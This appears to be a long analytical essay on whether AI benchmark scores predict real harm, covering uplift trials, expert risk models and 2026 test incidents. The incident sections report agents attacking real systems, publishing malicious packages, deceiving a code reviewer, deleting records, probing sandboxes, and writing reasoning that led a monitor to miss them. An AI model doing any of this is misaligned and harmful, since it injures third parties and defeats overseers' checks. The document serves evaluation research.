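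The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that combines the results of all five tasks and allows for differences between participants. The table shows the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often.

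| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The ratio for the core sequence rises above 1 because the statistical model also uses results from the separate tasks, and the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (one-sided p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are not independent, because participants had to finish the early steps to reach the later ones.

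The best single estimate is an uplift of about 1.4 times per task, but the data are compatible with anything from a 25% decrease to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers also chose this analysis after the fact, because so few people had completed the tasks.

How people used the models suggests that elicitation and usability limited how much the models helped. Participants in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On another task, the models often gave wrong technical details. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

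These results don't show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence almost two-thirds of the time. A determined attacker might also have colleagues, more practice with AI, and years instead of eight weeks. In other ways the trial was easier than real misuse, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Someone who helped run the trial writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

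The trial also included nothing like the models of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It ended on August 22, 2025, about two weeks after participants got access to GPT-5, so they used older models for most of the eight weeks. People may also have become better at working with AI since then. The GovAI essay recommends running new trials, ideally every six months, to keep checking benchmarks against what people can do.

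The trial also can't rank developers, because participants could switch freely among the three companies' models and the researchers measured the uplift from having all of them. To test whether the higher-scoring of two models helps people more, researchers would have to assign a separate group to each. If 6.6% of people succeeded with the first model and the odds of success were twice as high with the second, the researchers would need about 400 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To check whether benchmark scores predict uplift across a dozen models, they would need a similar group for each model.

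### Larger gains at a computer

The same generation of models did very well on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, which the participants could use, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Novices also gained much more from AI when they could do the whole task at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on questions from eight biology benchmarks. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and its published interval corresponds to accuracy roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times as high.

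On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The sample was also small, with ten novices answering the written and multiple-choice questions and 47 others doing the programming and longer problem-solving tasks.

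Participants using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% by themselves, and novices using them scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Novices who can't judge whether an answer is correct may reject it when it is.

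On one set of tasks, AI provided no measurable uplift. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and those with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. The test had flaws, including that part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests. Still, the result makes sense, because a model that is good at finding information adds little for someone who already has it. A model with a given capability score can therefore provide more or less uplift, depending on what people could do without it.

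Uplift was 3.5 times at a computer and 1.4 times in a laboratory, which fits the idea that physical obstacles reduce it. The comparison doesn't measure how much they reduce it, because the two studies had different participants and tasks, and their intervals overlap slightly. Both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the gap.

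### Models that help patients less than expected

There is also evidence from medicine. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial by Bean and colleagues in which people used language models to identify a patient's medical condition. The table shows how the share of correct answers changes as the setting moves from a benchmark to real use.

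| Conditions | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Model alone, complete case written by doctors | 95% |
| Model alone, one message written by a user | 83% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 64% |
| User's own final answer | 34% |

People without AI did as well as the users in the last row. About half of the 61-point fall comes from changes in what the model was given to work with, and better benchmarks could include those changes. The other half appears only when users decide for themselves, which no test of the model alone can measure. Raman and colleagues warn that the split comes from one trial. The last 30 points are what remained after the other two steps, so they may include causes besides the users' judgment.

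The size of the fall depended on the kind of question. Alone, the models were much better at naming conditions than at choosing what the patient should do, such as staying at home or going to hospital. They chose the right course of action 56% of the time, and their users did so 44% of the time. Users, however, did better at this than at naming conditions. Lucky guesses may explain part of the reversal, because there were fewer courses of action to choose from. Even so, subtracting the same number of points from both of the models' scores would not have given the users' scores.

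Raman and colleagues discuss two other studies that show different gaps between test scores and practical results. When Hager and colleagues tested models on real patient records instead of medical licensing exams, performance fell by up to 15%. No users took part, so the drop came from the cases themselves. Abaluck and colleagues studied health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. After reading a model's advice, the workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses, and they thought the notes it had helped with were better, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

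These studies show that a model's score can be nearly perfect while its users gain nothing, and that asking users whether the model helped is no substitute for measuring what they did. The participants wanted to get well or to help others, however, so the studies are not evidence about misuse. Someone planning harm might be more patient, ask several models the same question, or already know the subject.

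### Asking experts what a score means

A benchmark score doesn't measure harm, so anyone who wants a risk estimate has to convert the score into one. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to do this using expert judgment. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

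The experts considered a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company. The researchers showed them one Cybench exercise at a time, told them to assume it was the hardest a model could solve, and asked for the probability that the group would succeed in creating malware with that model's help. Forecasters in an earlier study had put the probability without a model at 25%. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

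Only seven experts answered throughout, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the benchmark means. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other thought that competition exercises are tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. The final estimates for an exercise that took the fastest team 42 minutes ranged from 35% to 45% in the first group and were 27% or 28% in the second.

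Members of each group saw one another's estimates before finalizing their own, so the study has closer to two independent opinions than five. More benchmark data wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups had the same data.

### Nine simulated kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimate

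yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, criminal groups lock the files of small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom. The researchers assumed that without AI, ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million. That comes to $102 million a year.

They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor. The researchers combined these estimates using a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from distributions fitted to that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this 100,000 times gives a distribution of yearly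 harm instead of a single figure. The results for ransomware attacks on smaller firms were as follows.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every task on both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first range spans a factor of about 200 and the second a factor of about 100. They overlap almost completely, so a yearly harm of $200 million wouldn't show which kind of model the attackers had.

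The figures in this table, like those for the other eight scenarios, come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented cybersecurity specialists. Nine human experts also worked through the ransomware scenario. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total harm, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Running the simulation 100,000 times smooths the distribution but adds no information beyond Claude's estimates for the five specialists.

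The simulated judgments were also sometimes inconsistent, implying less risk from a model that could solve a harder task even though the instructions stated that it could also solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, access to 2025 AI lowered the estimated harm. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the simulated experts' ranges being narrower than those in the original data.

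The translation is weakest where neither benchmark tests anything like the factor being estimated. The researchers tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because it contains cryptography exercises, but they admit the two are probably barely related. They found no suitable benchmark for tricking people, which is how many attacks begin. The estimates also leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get around a model's safeguards. Two developers' models that solve the same tasks would therefore get the same risk estimate, even if one refused far more requests.

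Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They publish them so that critics can point to the factor they disagree with, and the figures are useful for that.

### Judgments and outcomes

A mapping from scores to harm can be internally consistent and still be wrong. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes checks on the simulated experts. Their estimates rose with task difficulty, changed sensibly when the imagined attackers or defenders became stronger, and closely followed those of one of the two human groups. These checks all compare opinions with other opinions. The researchers say there is too little data on harm caused with AI to test the estimates against outcomes, so nobody knows whether they are calibrated.

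Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast how many novices would complete the core sequence, which allowed a rare test of this kind of judgment.

| Group | Forecast | Result | 95% interval for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% | 2% to 15% |
| With AI | 27% | 5.2% | 1% to 13% |

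The forecast for the internet group falls within the interval, which is calculated here from the published counts. The forecast for the AI group is about twice the upper limit, so the forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. It is less certain that they overestimated the uplift, because the trial's results don't rule out the ratio of 2.25 they expected between the groups.

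Even a correct forecast of laboratory success would not test whether that success leads to harm in the real world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial that found a fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that much of the uplift would disappear outside the laboratory, which is plausible, but no trial could check it. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the actual trial's results and one another's forecasts, but a group can reach agreement without becoming more accurate.

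### What a low score can hide

The studies of users show that a high score can exaggerate how much people gain from a model. A low score can also understate it, because a model that fails a task might solve it with different prompts, different tools or more attempts. A capability score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

For example, in the original Cybench tests, which Murray and colleagues summarise, no model working without guidance solved an exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested several models, including some of the same ones, with its own supporting software. Each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 exercises that had taken people up to 32 minutes. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but a company that relied on the first would have underestimated what a skilled user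 could get from the same models.

A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognised that it was being tested and had been trained, or had some other reason, to appear less capable. Its score would then understate its ability. Ordinary refusals can hide ability too. For example, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero in one of their tests.

A score may not be a lower bound on a model's ability to solve new problems if the model memorised the answers or guessed well on multiple-choice questions. Even when it is, users may get less out of the model than testers do, though occasionally they get more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found the questions posted online.

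A high score on a dangerous task therefore gives a regulator good reason to look more closely at a model, even if most people couldn't make use of the ability. But a low score is a poor reason to clear a model unless the testers made a serious effort to raise it. Comparing developers is harder still, because each score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. If one model scores 60% after months of work by its own developer and another scores 50% after three days with an outside tester, the second may well be more capable. Testers could make scores easier to compare by giving each model the same tools and time, and by publishing how the score changed as they tried harder. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the model can probably do more than the score shows.

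## Can real incidents be used to test the scores?

OpenAI checked its frozen forecasts by counting bad replies. Incidents are a closer measure of harm, and they have happened at several developers. If the models that testers flagged later caused more incidents than the models they cleared, that would be direct evidence that the scores predict risk.

An ideal study would freeze each model's scores and the threshold for flagging a model before release. Every developer would take part and would also submit the scores of models it decided not to release. An independent body that didn't know the scores would then look for incidents, using one definition and searching the same share of each developer's records. The follow-up would last a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. OpenAI released four versions of its Thinking model in about eight months, so many products would be replaced before a year of follow-up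 ended.

The researchers would also have to record how much people used each model, since a popular model will cause more incidents than an equally risky one that few people use.

Nobody seems to have done such a study. In 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during tests at several developers, and these cases give some idea of whether one would be feasible.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of those runs acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

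AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's came from a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the 19 actions as independent events overstates the evidence that Mythos 5 is riskier than GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that has already taken one such action is much more likely to take another, since the second is often a step in the same plan. If the actions were independent and both models were equally likely to act in each run, a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would have a probability of about 0.002. Counting affected runs instead (9 of 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol) gives p = 0.02.

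Even the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI wrote that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. There may have been too few independent events for any p-value to mean much. In a more extreme example, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which a study of incidents should count only once.

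The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still misbehave in up to 28% of runs (the 95% upper bound), which is more often than Mythos 5 did. AISI designed the runs to compare two versions of the exercise, so it had no reason to give each model the same number of runs.

A mistake in the instructions also led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs than the other models, that could explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

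### What Anthropic had rated beforehand

Anthropic had published its ratings of Mythos 5 about seven weeks earlier, so AISI's runs were a real but accidental test of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rated its alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour, as very low. It found that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 also had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of resistance to prompt injection.

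The ideal study would choose its scores in advance, because someone who has already read about the incidents can use hindsight to pick out a measure that seems to have predicted them. For example, the card shows that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on reckless tool use, which means taking consequential actions that go beyond what the user asked for. That now looks like a warning, but Anthropic's automated audit had about 50 measures, and almost any new model will be slightly worse on a few of them. Mythos 5 also did much better on this measure than the older Sonnet 4.6.

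AISI's findings don't refute the "very low" rating, because it concerned catastrophic harm and specified no number or time period. Such a rating is hard to test, and it barely distinguishes one model from another. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same rating in that model's *System Card* (2026) and reported no new concerning alignment properties in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. If every model gets the same rating, every pair is tied and the AUC is 0.5, regardless of what the models later do.

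A decision during training gives better evidence that the scores contained some information. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach the model to accept failure instead of breaking rules, and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so it did not stop Anthropic from releasing that version, which employees found much more usable. The company now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

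The other cases offer even less to compare. At least seven models were involved in attacks on real systems that became public in 2026:

- GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, at Hugging Face
- Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal Anthropic research model
- a Meta model, which reportedly exploited a weakness in an outside company's service during a test

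Three of these misbehaved in versions that were not public products, so those versions had no published scores. OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol didn't cover attacks by agents.

### Comparing scores with Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents comes closest to linking each model's scores to its incidents. It covers four incidents in seven runs, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target in four runs, and deleted records in at least one.

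The Mythos 5 breach may have happened before Anthropic published its rating. Anthropic runs these exercises before it releases a model, and it didn't discover the first three incidents until July. A study that used only the card's date could then count the rating as a prediction of a breach that had already happened.

Anthropic later built simulations of the incidents and ran eight models through them. One simulation was a hacking task with no permitted solution. Another was a set of tasks that could be completed only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain an agent. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in the hacking task and how often it tried to get out of the sandbox.

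| Claude model | Severe harm in hacking task | Tried to leave sandbox | Known breach in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | No |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | No |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Early version |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | No |

Pairing each of the three models with a known breach with each of the five without gives 15 pairs. On the hacking task, the model with the breach did worse in 7 pairs, an AUC of 0.47, which is close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On the sandbox tasks, it did worse in 12 pairs, an AUC of 0.80. With so few models, even that result could be due to chance (exact test, p = 0.25).

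Neither figure is a fair test. Anthropic designed the simulations to reproduce the incidents, which gave them an advantage over any score chosen beforehand. The version of Opus 4.6 in the table isn't the early one that committed the breach. Mythos 5.1 came out after Anthropic had found the configuration error, so it probably never had the chance to attack a real system by the same route. Anthropic also doubts that the simulations rank the models precisely. It describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in every simulation, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

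In a third simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models attacked, including Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems. The test therefore can't rank ordinary models. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to hack rewards attacked in 38% of runs, which adds to the evidence that learned cheating can spread to more serious misconduct.

The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because they had made the company less certain. A buyer comparing the two cards would conclude that Mythos 5.1 is riskier than Mythos 5, even though the newer model did severe harm less than half as often in the simulated hacking task. The new rating may be reasonable, but because it was a response to the incidents, researchers can't use it to test whether ratings predict them.

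### Who looks, and what they count

Anthropic's search shows how much the apparent rate of incidents depends on which transcripts are counted. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one affected run in 23,500. After discovering a fourth incident among transcripts it had missed, it searched about 481 million, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. With seven affected runs, the rate was about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. To compare models, researchers would need to know how many times each one could have reached a real system.

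Developers that search more also find more incidents. The fourth case happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. A developer that had never searched would have reported no incidents and looked safer than Anthropic. Disclosures tend to cluster in time, presumably because one company's announcement prompts others to check. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers disclosed further cases on the same day, a few days after Anthropic's first announcement.

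The worst behaviour can be the hardest to detect. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads agents' transcripts, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. If a developer relied on this monitor to find incidents, a model that wrote persuasive excuses would have fewer recorded incidents than one that didn't.

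Outsiders have much less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out useful but sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. The paper defines incidents as events that directly or indirectly cause harm. AISI's case might not count under that definition, because nobody has found any harm.

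The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, records all 19 actions as one incident, *Incident 1633*. The entry names Anthropic and OpenAI as developers of the systems involved but doesn't give the number of runs. Its description mentions no identified harm, yet the entry lists software developers and GitHub users among those harmed. The database files later events with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported, so a model that repeats the same misconduct a hundred times may still have one entry. That is a sensible way to organise a catalogue, but a researcher who counted entries by developer would learn very little about rates of misconduct.

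Test conditions differ from public use as well. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 might therefore have no recorded incidents in a study of public use, even though Mythos 5 would rank among the worst models in a study of testing. Researchers would have to decide whether they were testing scores for models or for products, and a study of models should count the two as one.

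Test conditions are also changing. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access and adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Anthropic has introduced similar monitors. If models released in 2027 have fewer incidents of this kind, the reason may be safer tests rather than any change in the models.

### When a flag prevents the harm

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI may have prevented serious incidents, or it may have held back a model that would have done no harm. Without a public release, there will be no record of public use to show which. Good behaviour by the later GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't show that the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra was a false alarm,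 because the two models may behave differently.

If developers often act on flags, incident data will make a good test look bad. Suppose that 10 of 40 models would cause incidents if released unchanged, and a test has 80% sensitivity and specificity. It would flag 8 risky models and 6 safe ones. The table shows what researchers would see afterwards.

| What developers do with flagged models | Flagged models with incidents | Cleared models with incidents | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
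|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all unchanged | 8 of 14 | 2 of 26 | 80% | 57% |
| Withhold half, chosen at random | 4 of 7 | 2 of 26 | 67% | 57% |
| Withhold all | None released | 2 of 26 | 0% | Unknown |
| Fix all, then release | 0 of 14 | 2 of 26 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the test has led developers to fix eight dangerous models, but anyone who looked only at incidents would conclude that every flag was wrong. A worthless test could produce the same data. Researchers could tell the two cases apart only if developers recorded what they had changed and why.

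Releasing flagged models at random would solve the statistical problem, but no developer could justify it. A developer could instead run a withheld model on replayed conversations and publish how often it misbehaved. This would still provide some evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, though from another test rather than real use. Releasing the model to a small, closely monitored group would be closer to real use, if the developer judged the risk acceptable.

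### How many models would be enough?

Even a study with complete records would run short of models. Suppose that researchers followed 10 risky and 30 safe models and found an AUC of 0.75. Hanley and McNeil's standard formula gives the uncertainty of an AUC, A, based on r risky and s safe models:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (r − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (r × s)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the probability that two random risky models both score as riskier than the same safe model. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the probability that one risky model scores as riskier than two random safe models. Here they are 0.60 and 0.64, so

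SE = √(2.86/300) = 0.098

The 95% interval is 0.75 ± 0.19, or 0.56 to 0.94, so the score could be anywhere from barely better than chance to excellent. The next table gives the interval around the same AUC for other numbers of models.

| Risky models | Safe models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| 36 | 108 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 143 | 429 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

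A hundred models give a wider interval than forty if only five of the hundred are risky. Waiting for more releases therefore does little to narrow the interval unless some of them turn out to be risky.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent. If eight developers had each made five of the 40 models, and the intraclass correlation were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8. As a rough guide, the interval would then run from 0.49 to 1, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the score was useless.

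Medical statisticians have worked out how large a study of this kind should be. External validation means testing a prediction rule on cases that weren't used to build it. An older rule of thumb called for at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*, replaced this with a calculation. Researchers decide how precisely they want to estimate the AUC, the calibration slope, the ratio of observed to predicted cases, and the rule's net benefit, which measures how useful it is for decisions. They then calculate the sample size needed for each and use the largest.

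The ratio of observed to predicted cases gives the simplest example. For n models with a base rate φ, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about

√((1 − φ)/(nφ))

If 25% of models are risky and a score's predictions are right on average, the ratio of observed to predicted risky models is 1. With 40 models, the standard error is 0.27 and the confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.71, so researchers couldn't rule out that the score overstated the number of risky models by more than two thirds. Narrowing the interval to between 0.8 and 1.25 would take about 231 models, 58 of them risky. Estimating the calibration slope often requires even more models.

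### Leaving out one developer at a time

A buyer who wants to use a score on a new developer's models needs to know whether it works for developers whose models weren't used to create it. Researchers can check this by setting aside all the models from one developer, choosing the threshold using the rest, and testing how well the resulting flags work on the models they set aside. They then repeat this for each developer.

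Scores from *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) show why whole developers have to be left out. Zhao and Lin tested 12 models on office tasks in which company records determine whether an agent has permission to do what the user asks. The safety score is the share of runs in which the agent took no prohibited action, counting only tasks where it lacked permission.

| Developer | Models | Safety scores |
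|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 86.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% |
| Google | 2 | 89.5%, 98.2% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 93.8%, 96.3% |
| xAI | 1 | 91.1% |
| ByteDance | 4 | 62.7%, 74.3%, 82.2%, 83.2% |

If the four ByteDance models later caused incidents and the other eight did not, a threshold of 85% would classify all 12 models correctly, giving an AUC of 1. But flagging every ByteDance model regardless of score would do just as well. Leaving out one model at a time wouldn't expose the problem, because at least three ByteDance models would still be used to choose the threshold.

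Leaving out one developer at a time would show that the researchers' perfect result is not evidence of whether the score works at a new company. All the risky models come from ByteDance. If ByteDance were left out, the remaining data would have no risky models from which to choose a threshold. If any other developer were left out, its models would include no risky ones on which to test sensitivity.

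Zhao and Lin's 95% intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they don't indicate whether the scores would predict incidents at another developer. The scores would also barely distinguish the best models. In a further experiment, four of six models took a prohibited action in at most one of 84 runs.

Zhao and Lin based 18 of their 79 basic tasks on 37 public incidents. This makes the benchmark more realistic, but it also means those incidents can't be used to validate it. A fair test would use only incidents that happen after the tasks are finalized.

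Leaving out one developer at a time gives only one result per developer, and the results can vary a lot, as they did for Wang and colleagues' correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each omitted developer alongside the average. This part of the evidence will grow slowly, because new models appear every few weeks but new companies able to build leading ones appear much more rarely.

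## What accuracy does a flag need for the decision it serves?

A flag that leads to two more weeks of testing can be worth having even if it is wrong most of the time, but a flag that keeps a model off the market should usually be right. In the earlier example of 100 models, testers flagged 23, of which 4 were risky. Examining all 23 more closely would identify those 4 at the expense of 19 unnecessary reviews, which many regulators would consider well worth the effort. Blocking all 23 is much harder to defend because it would keep 19 safe models from customers.

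If testers use a score to clear models, exempting those that pass from further checks, it must miss very few risky ones. If they use it to condemn models, it must rarely flag a safe one. The same score can suit one use and fail the other, depending on its threshold. With the low threshold from the earlier example (95% sensitivity, 52% specificity), only 0.5% of cleared models are risky, but 91% of flagged models are safe. With the very high threshold (26% sensitivity, 99% specificity), 58% of flagged models are risky, but 3.8% of cleared models are too, which is not much lower than the 5% among all models.

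### Weighing catches against false alarms

Medical statisticians use a measure called net benefit to decide whether a test is worth following. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with the example of prostate biopsies. For AI models, it is

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × p/(1 − p)

where N is the number of models, TP is the number of risky models flagged, and FP is the number of safe models flagged. The probability p is the lowest probability of risk at which the decision-maker would act, which isn't the same thing as the threshold on the score.

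The fraction p/(1 − p) is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of catching a risky model, where p is the probability at which acting just breaks even. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this from the gain G from acting on a risky case and the loss L from acting on a safe one. At the break-even point, p × G = (1 − p) × L, so p/(1 − p) = L/G. A regulator who would act at a 10% risk therefore considers a missed risky model nine times as bad as a false alarm, so nine false alarms cancel out one catch.

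The table applies the formula to the flag that catches 4 of 5 risky models and wrongly marks 19 of 95 safe ones as risky. The last three columns give the net benefit per 100 models.

| p | How many times worse a miss is | Review flagged models | Review all | Review none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.9 | −5.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.8 | −18.8 | 0 |

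At p = 5%, following the flags is worth as much as finding three risky models with no false alarms. At 1%, reviewing every model is slightly better, and at 20% it is best to ignore the test and review nothing. To find where the best choice changes, let x = p/(1 − p). Following the flags beats reviewing none if

4 − 19x > 0, so x < 4/19 and p < 17.4%

and it beats reviewing all if

4 − 19x > 5 − 95x, so x > 1/76 and p > 1.3%

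These limits are the risks of a flagged model (4 in 23) and a cleared one (1 in 77, or 1.3%). A regulator who would review a model at a risk below 1.3% would review even a cleared one, so the test doesn't change the decision. In a medical example from the software guide *Decision Curve Analysis*, men with no family history of cancer have a 13% risk, so a man who would want a biopsy at a 10% risk should have one whatever his family history.

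The flag is useful to a regulator only if missing a risky model is between 4.75 and 76 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the regulator should review no models, and above it the regulator should review all of them.

That range is uncertain, because a sensitivity measured on five risky models could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. At 28%, the flag would be worth following only for p between about 4.5% and 6.9%. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. They accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed, which it clearly is with only five risky models.

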